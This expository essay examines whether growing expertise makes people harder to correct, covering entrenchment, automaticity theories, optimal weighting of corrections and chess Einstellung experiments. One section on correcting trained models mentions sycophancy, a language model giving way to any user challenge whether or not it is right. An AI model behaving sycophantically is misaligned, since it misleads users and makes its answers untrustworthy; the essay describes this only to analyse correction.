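# Does Growing Expertise Make People Harder to Correct? The Evidence and What Carries Over to AI Systems

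## What it means for skill to reduce responsiveness to correction

Modern research on expertise began with studies of chess masters, and researchers have mostly studied what skilled people do better than beginners. Fewer have studied whether people also become harder to correct as they gain skill, either because they are slower to drop a method that has stopped working or because they are slower to take in feedback that they have made a mistake. Engineers have reason to ask a similar question about artificial intelligence systems, which they often need to correct after extensive training.

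Two common expectations about experts conflict. One is that they are the easiest people to correct, because they know enough to see when something is wrong. The survey *How Experts Differ from Novices* gives a small example from algebra. Someone saws a board into two pieces, the first two-thirds as long as the whole board and the second four feet longer than the first. Experts quickly saw that no such board can exist, while some students worked through the equations and got a negative length. The same survey describes a historian with no special knowledge of Abraham Lincoln who read a set of documents on Lincoln's view of slavery. At first the historian explained away the contradictions much as a group of trainee teachers did, by pointing to things like speech writers and spin. Then the historian began to suspect that the real problem was ignorance of the nineteenth century, read on with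 that in mind, and ended with about the same understanding a Lincoln specialist had at the start. The trainees never moved past their first interpretation. This is only one historian, but the case shows how expertise could help someone who starts out wrong.

The other view is that experts are set in their ways. The management scholar Erik Dane, in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, summed up earlier research as suggesting that people lose flexibility as they gain expertise in a domain. Dane called this condition cognitive entrenchment, meaning a high level of stability in a person's organised knowledge of the domain. Dane also argued that experts can get around it. Much of the disagreement between the two views comes from loose use of the word "expert", and some from treating correction as a single event.

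### Expertise and the things that stand in for it

Expertise is reliably superior performance on the tasks of a domain, as measured directly rather than inferred from title or years served. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, use nearly the same definition and stress that the performance must be reproducible, since a single success may be luck. They cite work on economists whose extreme predictions came true but who did much worse on later ones. Experience is the time a person has spent in a domain or the number of cases they have handled. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, held that very high achievement requires extensive experience but that experience does not always produce it.

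Researchers often classify people by training or experience because these are easier to measure than performance. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of eye-tracking research in which six of the eight radiology studies defined expertise solely by level of training, years of experience or both. In 32 of the 62 evaluations of doctors in *Systematic review* (2005), performance fell with years in practice on every outcome, and in only one did it rise on every outcome. But in a later survey, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), 43% of 63 evaluations showed an at least partly positive link, 35% showed none and 22% showed an at least partly negative one. Neither result supports using years in practice as a measure of skill, and doctors with more years in practice are also older.

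Age has effects separate from those of skill. Larrick and Feiler describe research in which ageing made people more susceptible to the wording of a problem but better at resisting the pull of sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent. Giving up on a failing plan is one way of responding to correction, so age could make people either harder or easier to correct.

Standing among colleagues looks like a weak guide to accuracy, though not a worthless one. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The specialists rated their own expertise and one another's, then answered factual questions whose answers the researchers knew. In every workshop, people with more years of experience got higher ratings from their colleagues, and self-ratings closely followed colleagues'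 ratings, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). Colleagues' ratings did not significantly predict accuracy in any workshop, but each group had only 13 to 25 people, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to be statistically significant. In four of the six workshops, the people whom colleagues rated more highly did somewhat better on their first answers.

Rank may also change how people treat advice without changing what they know. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies in which people with more power took less advice, and the evidence suggested that this was because they were more confident. In two of the studies the researchers manipulated power themselves, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the result. Feeling like an expert could have a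 similar effect. *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* (Ottati, Price and colleagues, 2015) proposed that social norms entitle experts to be somewhat dogmatic. If so, anyone who comes to feel expert might claim the same entitlement, skilled or not. *How Experts Differ from Novices* describes a milder case, in which researchers and veteran teachers had all assumed that an expert knows all the answers. When they discussed this assumption, they realised it had held back their own learning, because they worried about looking competent and so did not ask for help.

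When a 60-year-old head surgeon dismisses a junior colleague's suggestion, skill may have nothing to do with it. The surgeon also has age, long experience, high rank and probably a high opinion of their own judgement, and we can't tell from the refusal alone which of these factors caused it.

### Where a correction can fail

A correction is outside information that a person's or system's answer, belief or method is wrong or inferior. It can come from a teacher, a test result or a bad outcome. A person or system is responsive to correction to the extent that it shifts its beliefs and behaviour towards what sound corrections support and resists unsound ones. For a person, this takes four steps: noticing that something is wrong, accepting the correction, changing what they do, and keeping the change.

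A driver who learned decades ago to pump the brake pedal on ice, so that the wheels would not lock, buys a car with anti-lock brakes. These do the pumping automatically and need a firm, steady press, so pumping the pedal now makes the car take longer to stop. The driver may not notice, because the car still stops and ice is slippery anyway. When a friend explains the new brakes, the driver may not accept it, because thirty winters without an accident can seem like better evidence than a friend's opinion. Even a driver who accepts the explanation may start pumping in the next skid before there is time to think. And a driver who practises the steady press in an empty car park, and gets it right all January, may go back to pumping the following winter.

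A beginner who learned in the new car never has this problem, so the older driver's skill does cause it. But the remedy depends on which step has failed. A sticker on the dashboard would help a driver who hasn't noticed the difference, but it would do little for one whose foot moves out of habit.

Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which consumers who already knew a lot about the subject learned less about the features of a new allergy medicine than consumers who knew little, apparently because they acted as if they knew all there was to know. When a cue indicated that the product was new, the knowledgeable consumers learned more than the others. Their difficulty seems to have been entirely in noticing that there was something new to learn, rather than in stubbornly refusing to learn it.

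Burgman and colleagues' workshops are more relevant to accepting correction. After giving their first answers, most participants discussed one another's estimates and then answered again in private, and average accuracy improved in all six groups. In a workshop of 13 frog ecologists, several of the most experienced people improved substantially after hearing clarifications and other opinions. The higher-status participants were slightly less accurate than the rest before the discussion and more accurate after it, although with 13 people neither relationship was statistically significant.

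Changing what one does is a separate difficulty because long practice produces automaticity, which is fast, low-effort performance that people find hard to interrupt at will. Larrick and Feiler note that experts often struggle to describe how they do what they do, and it is hard to alter a step that one cannot name. Researchers can only observe whether a change lasts by checking again weeks or months later, so a study that ends after a single laboratory session cannot measure it.

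### How far an expert ought to move

When an expert and a novice hear the same correction, the expert should revise their view less because they knew more to begin with. A smaller revision alone is therefore not evidence of rigidity.

For simple numerical estimates there is an exact rule. A person holds an estimate and then receives another one as a correction. Each has a standard deviation, roughly the typical size of its error, and the square of that is its variance. Assume that neither estimate leans systematically high or low and that their errors are unrelated. If the person moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the correction, the variance of the error that remains is

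(1 − *w*)² × prior variance + *w*² × correction variance

where "prior" refers to the person's estimate before the correction. This quantity is smallest when

*w* = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + correction variance)

That value of *w* is the optimal weight. A person should move that share of the distance towards a correction, given how reliable the correction is and how reliable their existing knowledge was.

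Suppose an expert and a novice each estimate how many weeks a building job will take, then receive a correction from a source with a standard deviation of 2 weeks. An expert with a standard deviation of 1 week should move 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, of the way toward the source's estimate. A novice with a standard deviation of 3 weeks should move 9 ÷ (9 + 4), or about 69%. If both guessed 20 weeks and the source's estimate is 23, the expert should go to 20.6 and the novice to about 22.1.

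It would be a mistake for the expert to move as far toward the correction as the novice does. Moving 69% of the way would leave the expert with a typical error of about 1.4 weeks, worse than the 1 week from ignoring the correction. Moving 20% would reduce the error to about 0.9 weeks. The novice has far more to gain and can cut a typical error of 3 weeks to about 1.7 by moving the right amount.

Under the same rule, a good learner moves less with each new piece of feedback. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* uses the rule to model people who choose between gambling options and learn from each payout. Every payout makes the learner's estimate of that option more certain, so the learner should give the next one less weight. With the novice's numbers from the building job, an ideal learner would move 69% of the way toward the first piece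 of feedback, 41% toward the second, 29% toward the third and 18% toward the fifth. As long as the world stays the same, this shrinking response is a normal sign of learning.

A learner has to stay somewhat uncertain when conditions can change without warning. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* (Kiely, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 120 adults on six games with such changes. In four of the games, participants updated more slowly as they grew more confident, which was close to the best strategy the researchers could find by simulation. In a game built around losses, however, 22 of 53 participants updated faster as they grew more confident, and they did worse as a result. None of the participants were experts, and confidence gained during one game may not affect updating in the way that confidence gained over a career does.

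On this account, people are rigid when they give a correction less than the optimal weight, and overconfidence is an obvious way for that to happen. Larrick and Feiler describe a test in which information technology professionals and undergraduates answered questions about the professionals' field by giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the truth. The professionals were more accurate but gave narrower ranges, and both groups' ranges contained the truth less than half the time. If errors follow a bell curve, people this overconfident treat their typical error as at most about 40% of its real size. In the building example, if everyone judges the source correctly, an expert this overconfident moves at most about 4% of the way instead of 20%, and a novice at most about 27% instead of 69%. Both are too rigid, but a researcher who saw only the 4% and the 27% might well blame the whole difference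 on expertise.

Few studies measure rigidity against the optimal weight, which requires knowing how accurate each person was beforehand and how accurate the correction was. Many record only how far people moved (the "weight of advice", in experiments with advisers). The formula also works well for a disputed number but hardly applies to a disputed surgical technique. If the correction is certainly right, its variance is zero and the optimal weight is 100% for everybody, so any failure to move is rigidity. For example, a chess player who sees proof of a forced win should play it, grandmaster or not.

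### Two ways to correct a trained model

In artificial intelligence, a model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically by running the program on examples a huge number of times, each time measuring how far the output is from the target and adjusting the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A language model trains on vast amounts of text, at first to predict what comes next.

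Developers can correct such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so its effects carry over into later use. Anyone can also correct the model in context by typing the correction into a conversation, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The model computes its next answer from the parameters and the text of the conversation, so the correction is lost when that text is gone, unless other software stores it and supplies it again.

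The four steps do not apply equally well to these two methods. If a user points out that a model has misdated a treaty, the model may well give the right date in its next answer, but it may give the wrong one again in a new conversation the next day. Correction within a conversation fails the step of keeping the change by design. Fine-tuning has no separate acceptance step, because it adjusts the parameters towards the examples whether or not they are true. The pertinent questions are whether the change takes hold and whether it survives later training. Language models can also be too yielding rather than too rigid. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give way to a user's challenge whether or not the challenge is right, and a tester who made only correct challenges would mistake it for excellent responsiveness.

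### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Laboratory puzzles in which a familiar solution hides a better one test whether people notice the better one. They work well in chess, where ratings measure skill directly, but if nobody tells the players that a better move exists, the results don't show how they would respond to being told. Researchers can also change the rules or setting of a task and watch whether skilled people adjust. Comparing only how far scores fall can mislead, because experts start higher. An expert who drops from 90 points to 70 has lost more than a novice who drops from 50 to 45, but still scores much higher.

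Experiments with advice come closest to measuring whether people give a correction the optimal weight, because researchers can control how good the advice is and record how far each person moves toward it. Many of these experiments use general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Niagara Falls, so they reveal little about professional skill. Medical records, by contrast, follow real decisions over years, so they can show whether doctors abandon a treatment once the evidence no longer supports it, and whether they stay away from it. But they seldom show why, and they usually include years in practice rather than a measure of skill.

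Forecasting tournaments measure skill by scoring forecasts against what later happens, and they can log every revision. But entrants volunteer to be scored, so they are probably more open to correction than most professionals. Historians of science can follow resistance to a new theory over decades, but they have difficulty separating the effect of a scientist's age from that of the scientist's reputation or stake in the old theory. Studies that train people to be more flexible can establish cause and effect if they assign people at random, and can provide some evidence of whether the change lasts if researchers test participants again later.

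Artificial networks allow experiments that nobody could run on people. A researcher can copy a trained network exactly, give each copy a different correction, and vary the amount of earlier training while holding everything else fixed. Concerns about career or reputation don't confound the results. A researcher can also ask a language model the same question many times, following it each time with either a sound or an unsound challenge, in equal numbers. These results are hard to compare with human ones, because a network and a person may become hard to change for different reasons.

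## Why skill might make people rigid, and why it might not

The usual explanation for rigidity in skilled people is automaticity. In the 1960s the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided the learning of a skill into three stages. Someone learning to drive first thinks about each step of changing gear, then joins the steps together and makes fewer mistakes, and finally changes gear while chatting to a passenger. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet note in *Inflexibility of Experts* that performance in the last stage is automatic. A learner who is still thinking about each step can apply a correction on the next attempt, but a practised driver has to interrupt an automatic routine. If this explanation is right, people should find a method harder to change the longer they have practised it, even if they know it is wrong and want to change. The explanation would be wrong if veterans who accepted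 a correction switched as easily as beginners.

Fitts and Posner described the stages of learning, but their description doesn't explain why practice should have this effect. The psychologists John Anderson and Gordon Logan each proposed a mechanism.

### How practice puts the familiar answer first

Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, treated a skill as a large collection of production rules, each pairing a condition with an action. In geometry, for example, one rule is that if the goal is to prove two triangles congruent, then try to prove their corresponding parts congruent. Learners start by copying worked examples and gradually turn them into rules. Each use strengthens a rule, and when several rules fit a situation, the stronger ones are more likely to apply. Anderson used this to explain why students' errors fade gradually, as the right rule gains strength. But the same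 process would work against someone whose strongest rule is out of date, because even a better rule would start out weak.

The same theory also gives some reason to think that skills can be corrected. Students who learned the programming language LISP from Anderson's computer tutor seemed to learn each rule separately, about 500 of them in a modest one-semester course, and they improved most between the first and second use of a rule. If skills are built this way, fixing one bad rule could leave the rest of the skill intact. These students had no old habit to replace, though. Practice may also make a rule narrower. In *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997), people learned rules that work in both directions, and the rules became easier to use in the direction they had practised.

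In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) proposed that people get faster with practice because they start remembering answers instead of working them out. Each time someone deals with a problem, they store a separate memory of it, which Logan called an instance. When the problem comes up again, all the stored instances race against the general procedure for working out the answer, and whichever finishes first can supply it.

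To test this, Logan had people check equations such as A + 2 = C, where the number says how many letters to count along the alphabet. People typically take 400 to 500 milliseconds longer for each extra letter. After 12 sessions, in which each problem came up 72 times, the number of letters made almost no difference to their speed. When they switched to the half of the alphabet they had not practised, each extra letter again added about 400 milliseconds. They had memorised answers and had not become much faster at counting.

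Memory can take over from look-up quickly. Suppose a post office clerk looks up the price of sending a one-kilogram parcel to Norway in a table, and stores a memory of the price each time. If the look-up and each memory take equally long on average, with the same random variation, each is equally likely to finish first. With *n* stored memories, the look-up therefore wins the race 1 time in *n* + 1, which is half the time after one parcel, one time in 10 after nine, and one time in 100 after 99. The look-up wins less often because more memories compete with it, even though no single memory gets faster.

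Giving the look-up a head start changes surprisingly little. In the simplest version of Logan's model, its chance of winning is

*a* ÷ (*a* + *n* × *m*)

where *a* is one divided by the average time for the look-up and *m* is one divided by the average time for a single memory. If the look-up is four times as fast as a memory, it still wins only 31% of the time after nine parcels and 4% after 99.

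Now suppose the price goes up. Logan did not work through a case like this, but the same arithmetic applies. If speeds are equal again, a clerk who has 99 memories of the old price and says whatever comes to mind first will be right one time in 100, because only the table gives the new price. The clerk can build up memories of the new price by checking the table every time, but needs 98 more parcels before the right price comes first even half the time. A newer clerk with nine old memories needs only eight. So the theory predicts that the more someone has practised the old answer, the longer relearning takes, at least if old memories do not fade. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, found something similar when they swapped the letters people had learned to look for with the ones they had learned to ignore.

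But Logan thought practised people could still choose not to act on their memories. The clerk can hold back the first answer that comes to mind and check the table. If the memories conflict, Logan suggested, people should ignore them and go back to the procedure. Skilled typists can stop within about a keystroke of making an error or getting a signal to stop. In Logan's view, automatic performance is a little harder to control only because it is faster and leaves less time to step in. Practice also adds a second way of doing the task without removing the first, so a practised person can be more flexible than a beginner.

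The psychologist Timothy Rickard ran similar experiments with made-up arithmetic. People had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem, but their speed did not improve along the curve Logan's theory requires. These results count against Logan's idea of a race between memory and calculation, but they give no reason to doubt that memory replaces calculation.

The clerk may still not check the table. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that experts' first impressions are strong enough to make checking feel unnecessary, while novices' weak impressions prompt more careful thought. The argument is theoretical, but it offers a plausible explanation of how automaticity could make it harder to notice an error as well as to change a habit.

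### Entrenched knowledge

Dane's idea of cognitive entrenchment concerns what experts know more than how fast they act. *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment* (Phan and Ngu, 2021) quotes Dane's suggestion that experts' schemas (organised bodies of knowledge) may become stable partly because experts use them so often. New rules and principles then become harder to accommodate. Automatic habits should cause most trouble when people are in a hurry, whereas an entrenched expert could think about a correction for a week and still reject it.

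Dane proposed that entrenchment also depends on the task environment and on where experts direct their attention. A tax adviser in a country that rewrites its tax code every year has to keep revising what they know, so they should be less entrenched than an equally skilled adviser in a country that has barely changed its code for decades. An adviser who spends some time on problems outside tax should also be less entrenched than one who thinks only about tax. This proposal would be wrong if equally skilled experts were equally rigid whatever their working conditions.

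Dane's paper synthesizes earlier research and reports no new test. Some of the later work is conceptual too. Phan and Ngu argue that entrenchment can be useful because sticking to a familiar method saves mental effort, and that people may choose it for that reason. This seems right as long as the method still works, but they apply the idea very broadly. One example is a student who is good at history and keeps it as her major although her family worries about jobs. That may be a sensible decision, and if it counts as entrenchment, then almost any firm preference does. They also discuss the football manager José Mourinho, who won more than 25 titles and then had less success, which some commentators blame on outdated tactics. This example is weak because a manager can also start losing when rival clubs have better players.

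*The Pace of Change and Creative Performance*, by Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, offers perhaps the most interesting evidence on Dane's conditions. It compares theoretical mathematicians who specialised narrowly with those who worked more broadly, using the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment (an outside event that changes people's circumstances much as a researcher might). Generalists did better when their field was changing slowly, but specialists gained the advantage when the pace of change increased.

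This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of entrenchment, in which narrow specialists should struggle most with rapid change. It also fits poorly with the idea that attention outside the domain protects people from becoming rigid, but it could fit the idea that a changing environment keeps specialists from becoming rigid. The study measured creative performance and compared two kinds of mathematician, so it does not show whether experts accept corrections less readily than novices.

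A direct test would need to compare experts with novices, because people with no expertise get stuck too. In *Sticky Models*, Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025) asked people to work out what predicted an outcome, and revealed the relevant variables gradually. Participants' final answers leaned towards the ideas they had formed from the first few variables, but only among those who put less effort into revising. This happened within a single experiment, so it can't have come from years of using a schema.

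Tests outside the laboratory are also hard to interpret because experts may have good reasons not to change. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which studies scientists after the rise of deep learning, notes that staying with an established line of work can be a rational response to evaluation systems that reward steady output. A scientist who does this may understand the new methods well.

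### How expertise could keep people flexible

The case that experts stay flexible starts with chess. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in 1973 that after a brief look at a chessboard, experts could reproduce much more of the position than novices. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) notes that most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Chase and Simon proposed that experts store familiar groups of pieces as single units, or chunks. Later research suggested that experts hold more chunks in long-term memory than this explanation allowed for. To account for this, Fernand Gobet and Simon proposed in their template theory that some chunks grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A player can then recognise a familiar type of position and quickly fill in where the remaining pieces are.

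Chunks become more finely divided with experience, which can make experts more flexible even though they tend to see what they have seen before. A novice gardener may treat all yellow leaves as a sign of thirst, while an experienced one checks whether the yellowing began on old or new leaves and whether the veins have stayed green. Green veins on new leaves suggest an iron shortage, and old leaves that turn yellow all over suggest a nitrogen shortage. These problems have different remedies, so the gardener who knows more has more ways to respond and more chances to notice that the usual one doesn't fit.

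Bilalić and colleagues conclude that greater expertise should make people less likely to get stuck in a stereotyped way of acting. If the strongest experts got stuck on familiar solutions as often as weaker ones, that would be evidence against chunking and template theory.

The theory also implies that experts should be flexible only where they have learned patterns to draw on. *Emergence is Overrated* gives two examples that fit. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding the hidden figure in *Where's Waldo* pictures, and blindfold chess experts lost track of the pieces when the moves were random. An expert might therefore respond very well to an ordinary correction within the domain, but no better than anyone else to one that changes the domain itself.

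Ericsson had a different reason for expecting top performers to stay flexible. He accepted that automaticity reduces people's control, but argued that the best performers deliberately resist it. Most people practise until they are good enough, then let the skill become automatic and stop improving. Those who reach the top keep setting goals slightly beyond their ability and monitoring their performance, so that they can still change it. This would help explain why years in practice are such a poor guide to how well doctors perform. If he is right, a violinist who is still improving after 20 years should also find it easier to change a bowing technique than one with the same experience who levelled off long ago.

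Even if that prediction is correct, it would be hard to tell what causes what. Improving for 20 years requires accepting many corrections, so people who resist correction may drop out before they reach the top. Ericsson and Logan also disagree about whether resisting automaticity is necessary. If Logan is right that people can control automatic performance nearly as well as any other kind, a violinist could bow automatically and still change the bowing when a teacher asks.

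### The seconds after the first answer

These theories are more alike than their predictions. Bilalić and colleagues point out that in template theory and in Anderson's and Logan's accounts, the familiar solution comes to mind first, quickly and almost unavoidably. Dane and Ericsson could accept this too. An expert's first thought is therefore weak evidence of whether the expert is rigid.

What happens next depends on what else the expert knows. Suppose a senior doctor has seen 990 rashes with a common cause and 10 similar-looking ones with a rare cause, while a junior doctor has seen 99 and one. In Logan's race, the common cause comes to mind before the rare one 99% of the time for both of them. But suppose both hold back that answer and think for another eight seconds. In the simplest version of the model, if memories keep surfacing independently, the chance that at least one of *k* memories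 surfaces within *t* seconds is

1 − *e*^(−*kt*/*T*)

where *T* is the average time that a single memory takes. If *T* is 20 seconds, the rare cause has a 98% chance of occurring to the senior doctor and a 33% chance of occurring to the junior one. The senior doctor would look no better than the junior one if both had to answer at once, and much better if both had a few more seconds.

Logan did not make this calculation, but it shows that a theory of automaticity can predict flexible experts as well as rigid ones. Bilalić and colleagues similarly point out that either Anderson's theory or Logan's could explain why the very best chess players find an unusual solution. Those players might have stronger rules for it, as in Anderson's theory, or more memories of it, as in Logan's.

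The calculation assumes that the first answer does not interfere with the search for a better one, and this may well be false. In Logan's theory, people retrieve what is associated with what they are attending to. If thinking of the common cause makes the doctor look mainly at features that fit it, memories of the rare cause may not surface, and the senior doctor's extra experience may not help much. A first answer that seems good enough also gives the doctor little reason to keep looking.

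Template theory suggests the senior doctor has a good chance of noticing the one detail that doesn't fit. Ericsson would expect the same of a doctor who still monitors their judgement, but not of one who stopped improving years ago. A doctor who is entrenched in Dane's sense might see the detail but explain it away.

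## Experiments in which a familiar solution hides a better one

Psychologists have tested what happens after people find a first answer by giving them problems that have both a familiar solution and a better one. The best-known of these experiments, published by Abraham Luchins in 1942, used imaginary water jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one problem, which is to measure out exactly 100 units with jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jug, then use it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice.

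Luchins's volunteers solved five problems with this method. It also worked on the next two, but so did a much shorter one. To get 20 units from jugs of 23, 49 and 3, for example, someone can use the long method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3) or fill the first jug and pour off 3. More than 80% of the volunteers kept using the long method. Luchins then gave them a problem that only the short method could solve. Getting 25 units from jugs of 28, 76 and 3 would be such a problem, because the long method gives 42. Bilalić and colleagues report that 64% of the volunteers failed this last problem, compared with 5% of a control group who had not done the five practice problems.

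This is the Einstellung effect, a failure to find a better solution because a familiar one comes to mind first (*Einstellung* is German for "attitude"). The volunteers who failed the last problem had some evidence that the old method didn't work, since their sums kept coming out wrong. Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020), in *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*, repeated the experiment and asked some participants to think aloud. Those who got stuck tried one variation of the old method after another, but none worked.

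Solving five water-jug problems doesn't make someone an expert, though. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes fixation that comes from a few minutes of practice from fixation that comes from expertise, and Luchins demonstrated only the short-term kind. If anything, his result is a reason not to blame expertise too quickly, because so little practice produced the effect.

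### Chess positions with two solutions

Chess is well suited to studying long-term familiarity, because strong players have known certain winning patterns since childhood. In smothered mate, for example, a player gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square, then delivers checkmate with a knight.

In 1990 the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave 12 chess players four problems that they could solve with smothered mate, followed by a position that allowed smothered mate but also had two shorter wins. Ten of the 12 missed both. He then had half the players practise one of the shorter wins and half practise the other. When they saw the position again, they used the win they had just practised and missed the other one. In another experiment, with two groups of six, players chose the best solution 11% of the time when a more familiar one was available, and 69% of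 the time when Saariluoma had moved one piece so that the familiar one no longer worked.

Saariluoma's players were not especially strong, and he had told them to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to look for a second one. Bilalić and colleagues therefore tested 34 stronger players and set no time limit. Chess ratings average about 1500, with a standard deviation of 200, so even the weakest group, the candidate masters, was about three standard deviations above the average player. The researchers showed the players a position with a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three, asked for the shortest win, and recorded them thinking aloud.

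Players who missed the shorter win then saw a second version of the position, with one black bishop on a different square. The new placement ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter win. Another 24 players, all weaker, saw only the second version.

| Group | Average rating | Players | Found the shorter win when smothered mate was possible | Found it when smothered mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
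| Grandmasters | 2554 | 6 | 100% | not needed |
| International masters | 2443 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | 8 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | 8 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | 8 | – | 0% |

Every grandmaster found the shorter win, but no candidate master did. The candidate masters were capable of finding it, because they all did once the bishop had moved.

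The researchers also fitted a statistical model that relates a player's rating to their odds of finding the shorter win (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). In this model, each drop of 100 rating points divides the odds by 3.67. A grandmaster rated 2550 has a probability of .64, so the odds are .64 ÷ .36, or about 1.78. For an international master rated 2450, the odds fall to 0.48, which is a probability of roughly .32. The probability falls to .12 for a master rated 2350 and .01 for a candidate master rated 2150.

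These probabilities are probably too low. A model of this kind normally reproduces the total number of successes in the data it was fitted to, but these probabilities imply about seven successes among the 34 players, and there were 11. The factor of 3.67 is also imprecise, since its standard error is compatible with values from about 1.4 to 10. The experiment gives good evidence that stronger players did better, but not much evidence of how quickly the odds change with rating.

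To estimate how much the familiar solution hurt the experts' performance, Bilalić and colleagues looked for weaker players who did about as well when no familiar solution was present as the experts did when one was. International masters (50%) did about as well as class A players (63%), masters (18%) about as well as class B players (13%), and candidate masters as badly as class C players. In each case, the familiar solution lowered the stronger group's performance to that of players rated about three standard deviations, or 600 points, below them. By the standard rating formula, a player with a 600-point advantage should score about 97% of the points in a match.

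The comparison involves very few players, however. The 18% is two players out of 11, and the 13% is one out of eight. The candidate masters and the class C players tied at zero, and would have tied even if the true effect had been larger.

A second experiment makes the estimate more believable. Bilalić and colleagues gave 36 other strong players more ordinary positions, allowed five minutes for each, and asked only for the best move. On the four harder positions, grandmasters and international masters found it 92% of the time, about the same as class A players who saw versions without the familiar move (91%). Masters did about as well as class B players (69% and 66%), and candidate masters did somewhat worse than class C players (35% and 47%). Here a drop of 100 rating points divided the odds of finding the better move by only 1.82. On a fifth, easier position, every expert found the better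 move even with the familiar one available, while fewer than half of the class C players did. So whether a player gets stuck depends on how hard the better move is for that player.

In the first experiment, everyone noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. The grandmasters found it after a median of 7 seconds, and the masters who missed it gave up after 8, so the stronger players did not succeed by trying harder. This fits the idea that stronger players have more to retrieve in the seconds after the first answer. In the second experiment, though, grandmasters and international masters saw the better move straight away about half the time. This is hard to explain with Logan's race between memories, because these players should have had more memories of the familiar move. Bilalić and colleagues think template theory explains it better, because in that theory experts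 recognise patterns by small details of the position.

Even grandmasters can get stuck if the position is difficult enough. In a third experiment, the researchers showed three similar positions to 12 specialists in one line of play, including five grandmasters. A certain pawn advance was the right plan in the first position. It was wrong in the second because a bishop stood on a different square, and right again in the third because a knight had moved as well. All 12 players solved the first two positions, but only four of the grandmasters and none of the other players solved the third. Most of the players considered the advance in the third position but rejected it because they knew that the bishop's position was normally a reason not to play it.

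Experts also underestimated how easily other experts get stuck. Twelve players with an average rating of 2231 saw both solutions to the smothered-mate position and guessed how many people would find the shorter one. They guessed 86% of international masters, 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. For the positions in the second experiment, they were nearly right about the strongest players but guessed that 73% of candidate masters would succeed, when 35% did. Some of this overestimation is probably hindsight, because they had already seen the answers. Still, an expert who thinks no colleague could miss such a move is unlikely to worry about missing one.

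### Whether skill is to blame

These results don't show that experts are less flexible than novices, though other researchers have sometimes read them that way. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, a later article about leaders with specialist knowledge, cites the chess experiments when explaining why experts tend to be less flexible. To show that, the experiments would have needed novices who found a win that experts missed. When Bilalić and colleagues gave the smothered-mate position to some players weaker than candidate master, all of them missed the shorter win. Such players also did far worse than the candidate masters on the harder positions in the second experiment.

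A familiar solution does interfere more as skill rises, but only up to a point, after which it interferes less. Class C players could not find the shorter win even when it was the only one. Candidate masters found it 100% of the time when it was the only win, but 0% of the time when the familiar win was also available. For international masters, the rate fell from 100% to 50%, and for grandmasters it did not fall at all. If you followed one player from a rating of 1500 to 2500, you might see familiar patterns get in the way more and more for years, and then less and less. The views that experts are rigid and that they are flexible could therefore both be right, but about different stages of the same career.

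The experiments compared different players at different levels instead of following the same players through their careers, and players who find it easy to drop a first idea may be more likely to become grandmasters. The results are consistent with Bilalić and colleagues' conclusion that the way to avoid inflexibility is to gain more expertise, but they don't show that further training would have helped any particular candidate master.

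### Where the players looked

The players who missed the shorter win all said they had looked for one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describe an experiment that checked this by tracking the eyes of candidate masters. Five players saw the position with both solutions. They found the smothered mate and said they were searching for something shorter, but never found it. During the search they kept looking back at the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter win. Another group saw only the version without the smothered mate. These players looked at both sets of squares about equally at first, then began to concentrate on the right ones shortly before they announced the answer.

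The first idea also kept interfering when it was no longer possible. Players who had already seen the position with both solutions took 78 seconds to solve the version without the smothered mate. Players of similar strength who had not seen the position before took only 37 seconds. This is evidence against the assumption, made in the earlier calculation about rashes, that a first answer does not interfere with the search for a better one.

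Bilalić and colleagues argue that recognising a familiar pattern draws people's attention to whatever fits it and away from everything else, without their being aware of it. This is plausible, but where the players looked does not prove why they failed. They may have failed because they looked at the wrong squares, or they may have looked there because they were still thinking about the smothered mate. Bilalić and colleagues also suggest, as a proposal for future research, that the same process could be behind many other biases, such as the tendency of scientists to overlook evidence against their theories.

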